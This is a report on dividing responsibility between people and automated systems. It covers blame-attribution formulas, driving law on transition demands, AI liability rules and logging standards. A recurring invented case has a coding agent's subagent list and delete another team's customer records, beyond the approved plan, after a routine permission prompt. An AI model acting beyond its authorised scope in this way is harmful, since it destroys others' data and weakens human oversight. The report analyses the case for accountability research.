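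In one example, a system warns of a condition that is present in 20% of cases. The probability of the condition is 72% given the warning alone, 1% given the person's own observation alone, and 8% given both. The distance from the combined estimate is 0.58 for the warning-only estimate and 0.16 for the person's own, so the person's share of responsibility is 79%.

The person rejects the warning, but the warning turns out to be correct. Douer and Meyer's other measure scores how reasonable that choice was at the time. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the chosen action and U* is that of the best action. Rejecting the warning had the higher expected value, 7.6 against −8.4, so it scores 1 despite the bad result. Accepting it would have scored almost 0.

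Separating the quality of a decision from its outcome helps after an accident, but the second score depends on the units used for payoffs. If Douer and Meyer had divided every payoff by 100, accepting the warning would have scored 0.85 instead of almost 0, even though the situation was the same.

A developer who at 22:10 knew only what the phone displayed would have contributed none of the information. If nothing on the screen suggested danger, approving could still have been reasonable.

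### How much a yes or no can carry

The following calculation is original and does not come from Douer and Meyer. If a person says yes with probability p, the answer carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about anything, including what the agent does next. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic.

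| Answer | Split | Most it can carry on average |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | 97% to 3% | 0.19 bits |
| Plan | 61% to 39% | 0.96 bits |

An answer to a plan can therefore carry about five times as much information as an answer to a prompt. This amount is an upper limit on the user's influence through the answer, because someone who nearly always says yes seldom changes what happens. The actual influence may be lower, since some refusals are arbitrary or don't change what the agent eventually does.

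The limit does not measure responsibility. A user who studies every request and refuses the 3% that are dangerous gets the same 0.19 bits as one who refuses 3% at random. The figure is an average over refusals, which carry about 5.1 bits each, and approvals, which carry about 0.04. It leaves out the stakes, although one refusal in a year could save a company's database. It also leaves out what the user decided earlier, such as which credentials to give the agent.

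A user can also score high on Douer and Meyer's ratio when the number of bits is low. If nothing the agent knows predicts which 3% of requests the user will refuse, all of the uncertainty comes from the user, who would score 100%.

### Sharing blame across a sequence of decisions

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers teams whose members make many decisions, each affecting later ones. It compares the team's expected result with the best it could have achieved and divides the shortfall among the members.

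One way to divide it is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the members switching one at a time from what they did to the best they could have done. Each switch may improve the result, and a member's share is the improvement it adds, averaged over every possible order:

share of i = Σ w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members, S is any group without member i, and v(S) is how much better the result would have been if that group had acted as well as possible and everyone else had acted as they did.

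In the deletion case, any of the four parties could have prevented the whole loss, so whoever switches first is assigned all of it. Each party is first in a quarter of the orders, so each party's share is 25%. Unlike the degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to 100%, but they depend on who counts as a party. If the platform team were two people who both had to sign off on the credentials, there would be five parties with 20% each, and the developer's share would fall even though the developer had done nothing differently.

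Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that Shapley values can assign a member more blame for doing better. Here is an invented example with a driver and a system that can override the driver. The numbers are the value of each result.

| | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak driver | 40 | 60 |
| Perfect driver | 100 | 70 |

The actual driver is weak, so the override should be on, which raises the result from 40 to 60. But turning it on also raises the override system's Shapley share of the shortfall from 10 points to 15, because the calculation includes how each setting would work with a perfect driver, whom an override would hinder. A designer who tried to minimise the system's blame would therefore leave the weak driver without help.

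The researchers found the same problem in a simulation in which one agent moved around a grid and another could override it. They also prove that no method can meet all four of these requirements:

- It distributes the whole shortfall.
- It gives equal contributors equal blame.
- It gives no blame to members who made no difference.
- It never gives a member more blame for improving the team's result.

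Their alternative, average participation, does not meet the first requirement and meets only a weaker version of the last. In the driving example, it lowers the override system's blame from 16.7 to 6.7 points when the override is on, but leaves more than half of the remaining shortfall unassigned.

Investigators may also be unsure how each member tends to behave. In the simulations, using a best guess typically gave a member too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose giving each member the least blame consistent with the evidence, which means assigning less blame when investigators know less. The proposal follows the legal principle that it is better for guilty people to escape than for an innocent person to suffer.

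### When later decisions react to earlier ones

Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. One leading definition of causation counts the bodyguard as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But in that case the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic object in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Their own definition considers what each party knew when it acted, and excludes the bodyguard.

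The researchers' methods also prevent a party from reducing its share by being ready to do more harm. An assassin poisons a glass of water, but would have made another attempt later if he had not made this one. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula, he scores 1/2, because preventing the death would have required changing two of his actions. An assassin who would have tried only once scores 1. These methods give both assassins 1. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that would have found another way to delete the records should not have a smaller share than one that would have stopped.

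In simulated card games, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The calculations assume that the analyst knows exactly what would have happened after each alternative action. That is possible in a simulated card game, but with a language model the analyst would at least have to rerun the same situation many times.

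### Finding the failed step automatically

When a team of language-model agents fails, a developer may have to read hundreds of messages to find out why. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the cause instead. Its benchmark, Who and When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

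The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%. Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* had a model work out why a step happened, propose a correction and predict the result. This method found the right step in 47% of failures from automatically generated teams and 29% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for a simpler method. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these early results don't show the limit of what models can do.

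Better models will not remove one limit of the task, which is that it covers only errors recorded in the log. In the deletion case, the earliest decisive error in the agents' log is the 21:50 instruction that left out the words "our team's". The platform team's broad credentials came months earlier and would not be in the log, so the correct answer would still be the coding agent. That answer would help an engineer repair the agent's instructions, but a manager could mistake it for a finding about who was responsible.

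Jarmak recommends keeping humans in control of assigning causes. In one example, a single planning error produces four visible defects, and a counterfactual test helps separate the likely cause from its symptoms. A person can also look for causes outside the log.

### Tracking and tracing

A calculation can give everyone a share of responsibility without establishing whether anyone had the kind of control that makes a share fair. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for this kind of control.

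The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. In the deletion case, the developer's reason for the cleanup applied only to the team's own unused records. After 21:50, the agents would have listed the same records no matter who owned them, so the system had stopped tracking that reason 20 minutes before the developer approved the command.

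The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The developer may not have known that a subagent existed. The platform team may have known what the credentials allowed, but never considered itself answerable for what an agent did with them. If nobody met both parts of the condition, there is a responsibility gap, even though the four Shapley values add up to 100%.

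Douer and Meyer suggest using their measure to quantify meaningful human control, because they assume such control requires a person to make some causal contribution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to intervene while the system is working. A permission rule that stops agents from deleting other teams' records could satisfy both of their conditions if the person who wrote it understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. With that rule in place, the company would have more control over its agents than it had at 22:10, even if the developer answering prompts that evening contributed almost nothing.

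## Legal rules on who is responsible at each moment

Courts must decide who pays or is punished even when it is unclear who had control. Driving law has the most explicit rules for this, and some depend on whether the car or the person was driving at that moment. The person or company held responsible can differ between criminal law, which punishes offences, and civil law, which compensates victims.

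### What a transition demand requires

A transition demand is a signal from an automated driving system that the person in the driving seat must take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the best-known rules for these signals. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. According to a United Nations treaty record, it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

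While the system is on, it performs the driving task instead of the driver and must manage every situation, including its own failures. Handing control back to the driver follows a set order of steps.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Before any demand | Check that the driver is available, using at least two signs (such as blinking or a head movement) from the last 30 seconds |
| 0 seconds | Issue the demand, shut off films and other activities on its own screens, and keep driving |
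| By 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start to bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on, if the driver has not taken over |

The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, published in December 2025, describes this as a minimum of 10 seconds for the person to respond. But the regulation only sets the earliest moment at which the car may stop waiting and start the stopping manoeuvre, and after a severe failure the car may start it immediately. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the most it should aim for in this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop. The manoeuvre is meant for drivers who don't take over in time, though most drivers in experiments took over well within 10 seconds.

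The regulation also addresses two problems that pilots had with automation. If a driver responds to the demand just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. When the system does switch off, the car must not switch to another mode that still steers or controls the speed, so the driver does not have to work out which part of the task the car has kept.

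In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the UK government, the draft set no minimum transition period and left each manufacturer to justify its own.

### The British immunity

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for the person in the driving seat while an approved self-driving feature is on. Users-in-charge must be awake, sober and licensed, but they don't have to watch the road and are not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company designated as the authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally.

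The immunity ends when the car has issued a proper transition demand and the transition period has run out. The Act does not set the length of that period. It requires the government to make rules designed to ensure that:

- every lawful user, including users with disabilities, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally until the period ends;
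- the car alerts the user again at the end;
- the car deals safely with a user who does not take over.

If the car breaks the last of these rules and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity. The Act also protects a user who takes over just before a collision that the car has already made unavoidable, as long as their own driving meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The user's immunity also continues if the government withdraws the car's approval and the user could not reasonably be expected to know. But a user loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not approved to.

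These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### The German duty to stay ready

Germany's rules, in force since June 2017, leave more responsibility with the person. Under the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, anyone who switches on a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system demands it. The system must give the driver enough notice, according to the law firm Ashurst.

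A Bundestag paper on the rules explains that the driver must also take over without any demand if they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A driver who feels the car swerving between lanes would probably have to act before any alarm. If the driver was lawfully reading, a court would have to decide later what they should have noticed.

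The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, criticised the 2017 bill for shifting the remaining risks heavily onto the driver. The Bundestag printed the Bundesrat's comments with the bill.

### One demand in two countries

Suppose a car is driving itself towards roadworks while the person in the driving seat reads. The car issues a transition demand with a 10-second transition period. The British column assumes that the Act is fully in force.

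| Moment | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The person is immune from driving offences. | The person is the driver and may read, but must stay ready. |
| Seconds 0 to 10, the car still driving | The immunity continues. | The driver must take over without delay. |
| The person takes over at second 4 and hits a barrier at second 5 | The person is immune if the car's earlier driving caused the collision and a careful driver could not have avoided it. | The answer depends on whether the driver was at fault. |
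| After second 10, nobody has taken over | The person is liable as the driver, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response. | The driver has broken the duty to take over, unless something excuses the delay. |

A driver who finishes reading a paragraph and takes the wheel nine seconds after a takeover request loses no legal protection in Britain, but may have broken the law in Germany. German law requires the driver to take over "without delay", which means without culpable delay. The driver can take the time needed to understand the situation, but not to finish reading.

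The British rule is clearer for users, but it transfers legal responsibility at a fixed moment whether or not control has moved. At second 11 the car is still steering itself, and the person may still not know what is happening. The requirement that the car stop safely keeps this from being unfair in most cases. A user who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which is hard to do without the car's own record of the handover. A user who relies on the car's failure to cope needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

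The exact second when control passes matters less to anyone the car injures. In Britain, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. In Germany, the owner is liable even without fault, and the driver is also liable for negligence and the manufacturer for defects (Bergmann, 2026, lecture slides).

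### Driver assistance and the Tesla verdict

Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise them the whole time, and in law the system never takes over. British rules that take effect on 7 January 2027 will restrict how these systems are marketed so that buyers don't mistake them for self-driving ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

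A manufacturer can share liability for a crash despite the driver's continuous duty. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The other 67% fell to McGee, who had already settled with the victims.

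The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are not reduced to match Tesla's share of responsibility. They make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, so much less of the money depends on how responsibility is divided than on whether Tesla deserved punishment.

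Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for what a distracted driver did, and pointed out that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. On that view, Tesla contributed to the crash long before the last few seconds, as Uber did in Tempe. But the jury's finding does not bind other courts.

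Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which may overturn it. In July, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked that court to do so, arguing that carmakers have no duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

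### European duties for overseers and manufacturers

Software agents seem to have no equivalent of the transition period. No law makes a developer immune while a coding agent's actions are approved automatically, then liable again ten seconds after the agent prompts them. More general laws apply instead, and under most of them responsibility depends little on who had control at a given moment.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. This includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, overriding or reversing its output, and stopping it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,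 training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place. They consider taking over when a system fails to be the least demanding form of effective oversight, but the experiments with drivers suggest that even this is difficult.

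The two articles refer to information, means and authority, which are most of what control requires, but they set no minimum time for a decision. In the earlier example, a manager signs off hiring recommendations without engaging in the assessment. If the employer never trained that manager, or gave them no power to reject a recommendation, it has broken Article 26. If the manager has the training and the power but must sign 200 applications by noon, a breach is harder to establish.

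Both articles were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed this to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary software development, so these duties would probably not have covered the developer in the invented case of the deleted customer records.

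The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control. Member states must apply the directive through national law to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

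Under the directive, the victim can claim full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective agent even if a third person's mistake, such as a careless approval, helped cause the harm. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim's own carelessness contributed. A contract cannot remove the manufacturer's liability, so a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for an agent's actions would not protect the manufacturer from such a claim.

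But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. A private user whose defective coding agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but the company in the invented case would not, because it lost business records.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

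California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, these defendants can no longer argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The programmer's excuse in Matthias's Mars example is similar: the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. AB 316 does not determine who is liable, so the victim still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another party was at fault.

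Agency law might fill in more of the answer. It governs cases in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and it has long dealt with agents who do more than the principal wanted. The principal answers for an agent's act in these situations:

| Basis | Meaning | Possible example with a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | The principal told the agent to do it. | The user approved the command. |
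| Implied authority | The task or past dealings suggest that the agent may do it. | The user has let the agent do similar things many times. |
| Apparent authority | The principal's conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had permission. | A company put the agent on its website to deal with customers. |
| Ratification | The principal knowingly accepted the act afterwards. | The user found out and kept the benefit. |

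A human agent who goes beyond all four generally does not bind the principal to a contract, and may have to compensate the outsider who relied on it. The outsider can't get compensation from a software agent, because a program has no money and cannot appear in court. For accidents, by contrast, an employer is usually liable for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employee disobeyed an instruction. A delivery company, for example, can't escape liability for a crash by showing that it told its drivers not to speed.

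Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to software. Agency normally requires the agent's consent, which a program cannot give. The leading American summary of agency law, written in 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a program's unexpected malfunction is legally the same as any other tool's. Whether courts treat software as an agent or a tool, responsibility falls on a person or a company. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied the screening software, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent.

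In the invented case, the developer approved the command at 22:10, which looks like express authority for the deletion. The 21:50 search of another team's records is harder to classify. The developer never authorised it, and approving the deletion could not ratify the search, because ratification requires the principal to know the important facts. Implied authority is more worrying for developers, because if repeated permission creates it, someone who approves similar requests out of habit may be giving the agent legal authority without meaning to.

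The developer also could not give permission that was someone else's to give. In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to give the agent access, but the court found that Amazon probably had the right to refuse it. The case has since gone to an appeals court.

### A fixed party or shares that follow control

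Lawmakers who write rules for software agents could name one party that always pays the victim, or divide the loss according to who had control. Dividing the loss can take years. In the Key Largo case, the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal came later. Control of a coding agent may pass back and forth dozens of times in an evening, sometimes without notice, and a court would have to establish who controlled what at each point. If one party always pays, it also gains nothing by passing control to a person at the last second.

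If the law holds the person nearest the machine responsible, it creates a moral crumple zone, which is close to what the Bundesrat feared. Always holding the manufacturer responsible gives users less reason to be careful and may lead companies to hold back useful products.

Dividing the loss gives everyone who had some control a reason to use it well. It is also fairer to a developer who could not have known what a command would delete. But the exact shares are hard to justify. The jury gave no formula for Tesla's 33%, and the available formulas produce different shares depending on whom the analyst counts as a party.

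British driving law uses both approaches. The insurer pays the victim first, and the cost is then divided according to fault between parties who are better able to wait. The same arrangement would suit software agents if the organisation that deploys the agent paid first, because it chooses the supplier, the credentials and the permission modes. In the invented case, customers who lost money would claim from the company without having to find out what happened at 21:50.

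The company might then recover nothing from the supplier. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects AI suppliers to limit their liability by contract and to make human oversight a condition of the agreement. A supplier could cite the developer's eight-second approval as proof that the company had not supervised the agent properly.

Deciding in advance who pays does not work in criminal law, because it would be unjust to convict someone just for being easy to identify. A criminal court has to know who was in control at the time, which is why the British Act ties the user's immunity to the transition period.

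## Recording a handover

A driver who claims the British immunity may need the car's record of the handover. UN rules require a recorder in cars that drive themselves. Software agents produce far more data than such a recorder, but most of it describes what the agents did rather than who could have stopped them.

### The driving recorder

UN Regulation 157 requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the automated system starts, stops or asks the driver to take over. The driver can't switch the automated system on unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a trip, the car must normally respond at once by asking the driver to take over.

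| Event | Reasons the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| The system switches on | None |
| The system switches off | The driver used the off switch, or overrode the steering, accelerator or brakes |
| The car issues a transition demand | A planned or unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or open belt, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
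| The car reduces or ignores the driver's input | None |
| The car starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to stop by itself | None |
| The system or the vehicle fails severely | None |
| The car detects a collision | None |

Each entry gives the date and the time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version the car was running.

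An error of one second can matter in a takeover. Suppose the recorder puts a demand at 12:00:00 and the driver's takeover at 12:00:10. If each time could be off by a second, the real gap was between 8 and 12 seconds, so the record might not show whether a 10-second transition period had ended. Both times come from the same car, so the errors may largely cancel out, but the regulation does not guarantee this. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car identified an emergency, sounded an alert and gave up control within the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the regulation, a recorder would have preserved the order of these events, but not that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

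The regulation does not require the recorder to store who was in the driving seat, what the screen displayed or where the driver was looking, though manufacturers may record more than the minimum. The car must check that the driver is attentive before it hands over the steering, but it does not have to record the result. The list of reasons for switching off has no separate entry for a driver who takes the wheel in response to a demand, although that is the intended way to hand over control.

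Part of the explanation is that the recorder was designed mainly to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to 2022 minutes reproduced on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Its data could help settle liability, but that was not the main goal.

The crash recorders in ordinary cars are even less useful. The UN rules for them, as published on EUR-Lex, leave out the date, the time, the location and any information about the driver. Chen and Hynd (2025) add in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that these recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

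Chen and Hynd were advising the British government on a more detailed recorder, which would also store the driver's status and use of the controls, and anything the car did to prevent a takeover it assessed as unsafe. They write that if the data show the automated system was in control, the company behind it, not the user, would be legally liable. That is too simple for British criminal law, because the user's immunity can end while the car is still steering itself. An investigator would also need to know when the transition period ended and whether the car then dealt safely with a user who did not respond.

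The global rules for fully autonomous driving also require a recorder, as UN News reported in June 2026. They are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July as Regulation 185, which counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the new recorder should combine time-stamped events with continuous data around a trigger such as a collision. A proposed correction, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. If a driver ignored a demand to take over for 10 seconds and then crashed, the images would begin after the demand, and only the event list would show when the car issued it.

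### Who wrote the code

Software teams have recorded who did what for decades, mainly in version history. Git, the most widely used version-control program, stores an author, a committer and a time for each saved set of changes. These records can show both who wrote a fix and which maintainer adopted it. But as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, the usual command for tracing a line of code shows that someone changed it, but not whether it was a person, an AI or both.

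The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, record this in lines added to the description of each change. A "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check its licence and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI model and any specialised analysis tools, but not everyday tools such as Git, as halfbuilt's *Linux kernel AI coding assistant attribution rules* explains.

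These rules identify an accountable person before the code is added, which few other records do. They do not show that the person read the code, just as an approved prompt does not show that anyone read the command. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to put the rules in writing, did not commit to enforcing them.

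Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording AI contributions in more detail. The version published in January was an early draft for comment. Morph's *Agent Trace* lists what each record contains: the file and line numbers, whether the contributor was a human, an AI, a mixture or unknown, the model, a link to the conversation, and the related entry in the version history. A fingerprint of the content lets the attribution follow code that moves to another file. None of the listed fields records who approved a change or which permission mode was on, though the linked conversation might, if somebody kept it.

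In the invented case of the deleted customer records, all these methods could fail. Deleting rows from a database does not change any code, so the version history may have no entry to attach an author to.

### What the agents did

Records of an agent's actions are more useful here. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, represents a job as a tree of timed entries called spans. Each span can link to the one that started it, and conventions for AI agents standardize the names of details such as the agent, model and tool. Such a record could show that the coding agent started the subagent at 21:50 and how long the subagent ran. The link between their spans would not show whether the coding agent had authority to start the subagent.

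*Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a February 2026 draft (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), combines code attribution with a record of the whole session, including messages, tool use and reasoning. If the agents' instructions were stored word for word, an investigator could compare the 21:50 message with the plan and see that the words "our team's" had been dropped. The record would also include the developer's "yes" at 22:10, but it would include what the phone displayed only if the program had logged it.

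*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) comes closer to recording a handover. It proposes that a system store an agent's goals, limits and permissions when a task begins, and log the agent's state changes, activity, decisions, requests for help and interactions with people.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that drafts emails. A rule requires the person who started the task to approve each draft. The log shows the program working out whom to ask, what to ask for, when and through which channel, then waiting for a reply. The person replies by changing the date of an event, and the agent writes a new draft. The log therefore records control of the decision passing to a person and back. The entries shown do not include what the person saw or how long they had to answer. Cheng and colleagues did not evaluate the system.

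| Record | Authorship | Action | Authority | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 recorder | Does not apply | Yes | Whether the system was on | In part, from the times of the demand and the takeover |
| Version history | Yes, but not whether AI helped | Changes to files | No | No |
| Linux kernel lines | Yes, including AI tools | No | Who certified the code | No |
| Agent Trace | Yes, by line | Only through the linked conversation | No | No |
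| OpenTelemetry spans | Which agent and model | Yes | Not from the links alone | No |
| Birkholz and Heldt's draft | Yes | Yes | If a message granted it | Only if the display was logged |
| Cheng and colleagues' log | Which agent | Yes | Who had to approve | In part, from the request and the reply |

### What investigators need and the law requires

Ezell and colleagues (2025) listed what someone investigating an incident with an AI agent would need. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), the list covers logs, system documentation, access and information about the agent's tools. Each would help explain the deletion. The log would contain the command, and the documentation would explain why three blocked actions led to a prompt. With access to the system, an investigator could rerun the 21:50 instruction. Information about the database tool might show that it returned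 record numbers without their owners.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents for the safeguards they described. Records of an agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only 6 made clear at which points someone could stop an action, 2 explained how to recover from a bad one, and 1 described how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have safeguards that they do not publish, so these counts don't measure how agents work in practice.

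They argue that a log can be evidence when somebody has to answer for an action, but it cannot make them do so. A log may also fail to show what permitted an action, for example if it records a command but not the version of the rule that allowed it.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the supplier and the deployer monitor it. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require suppliers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

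For most high-risk systems, the article does not specifically require a record of who received control or what they could see. A hiring system's log might show that a manager accepted 200 recommendations, but not that each was on screen for four seconds. Like the oversight duties, the duty to log would probably not cover ordinary software development.

Interest in better records goes beyond Europe. In a report from an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. They say practices for systems of several agents are less mature and still being researched.

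### A minimal handover record

The following record is this report's own synthesis, not an existing standard. The time, scope and reason fields serve the same need as the driving recorder. The remaining fields cover what that recorder and most software logs leave out, especially the information, means and time that make up control.

| Field | What it contains | Question it answers about the deletion |
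|---|---|---|
| Time | When the handover began and when the receiver responded | Who had the decision when the list was made and when the command ran? |
| Giver | The person or program that passed on the task or decision | Who chose to involve the subagent? |
| Receiver | The person or program that got it | Whose decision was the deletion? |
| Scope | The exact instruction, and the permissions and credentials in force | Did the task cover another team's records, and did the credentials? |
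| Reason | Why the handover happened | Was the 22:10 request routine, or did it follow a problem? |
| Notice | Who was told, and how | Did the developer hear about the subagent? |
| Acknowledgement | A sign that the receiver knew of the handover | Did the developer know that the decision was theirs? |
| Information shown | What the receiver could see before acting | Could the developer tell who owned the records? |
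| Time available | How long the receiver had before something happened without them | Did the developer have to answer quickly? |
| Means of intervention | What a person could stop, change or inspect from where they were | Could the developer check the database? |
| Expiry | When or under what conditions the arrangement ends | Who had the next decision after the approval? |

The invented case left open what the phone displayed and how long the request would have waited. The entries below fill in those details.

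| Field | 21:25 | 21:50 | 22:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:25:00 | 21:50:00 | Sent 22:10:00, approved 22:10:08 |
| Giver | Developer | Coding agent | Permission program |
| Receiver | Coding agent, with a classifier checking its actions | Subagent | Developer |
| Scope | The plan approved at 21:20, for "our team's" unused records. The credentials cover both teams. | List "all customer records not updated in two years". Same credentials. | One deletion command. Approval also turns automatic approval back on. |
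| Reason | Developer changed the setting | Agent divided the work | Three blocked actions in a row |
| Notice | New mode shown on the laptop | None to the developer | Phone notification |
| Acknowledgement | Program confirmed the new mode | Subagent started. None from the developer. | Developer opened the request |
| Information shown | A description of the mode, but not which records the credentials covered | The instruction, but not the approved plan | The command, labelled as part of the cleanup, but not the records' owner or the reasons for the blocks |
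| Time available | No limit | None for the developer before the subagent started | No limit |
| Means of intervention | Interrupt the agent from the laptop | None without knowing of the subagent | Refuse by phone, but not inspect the database |
| Expiry | End of session, or three blocks in a row | When the subagent returns its list | On the developer's answer |

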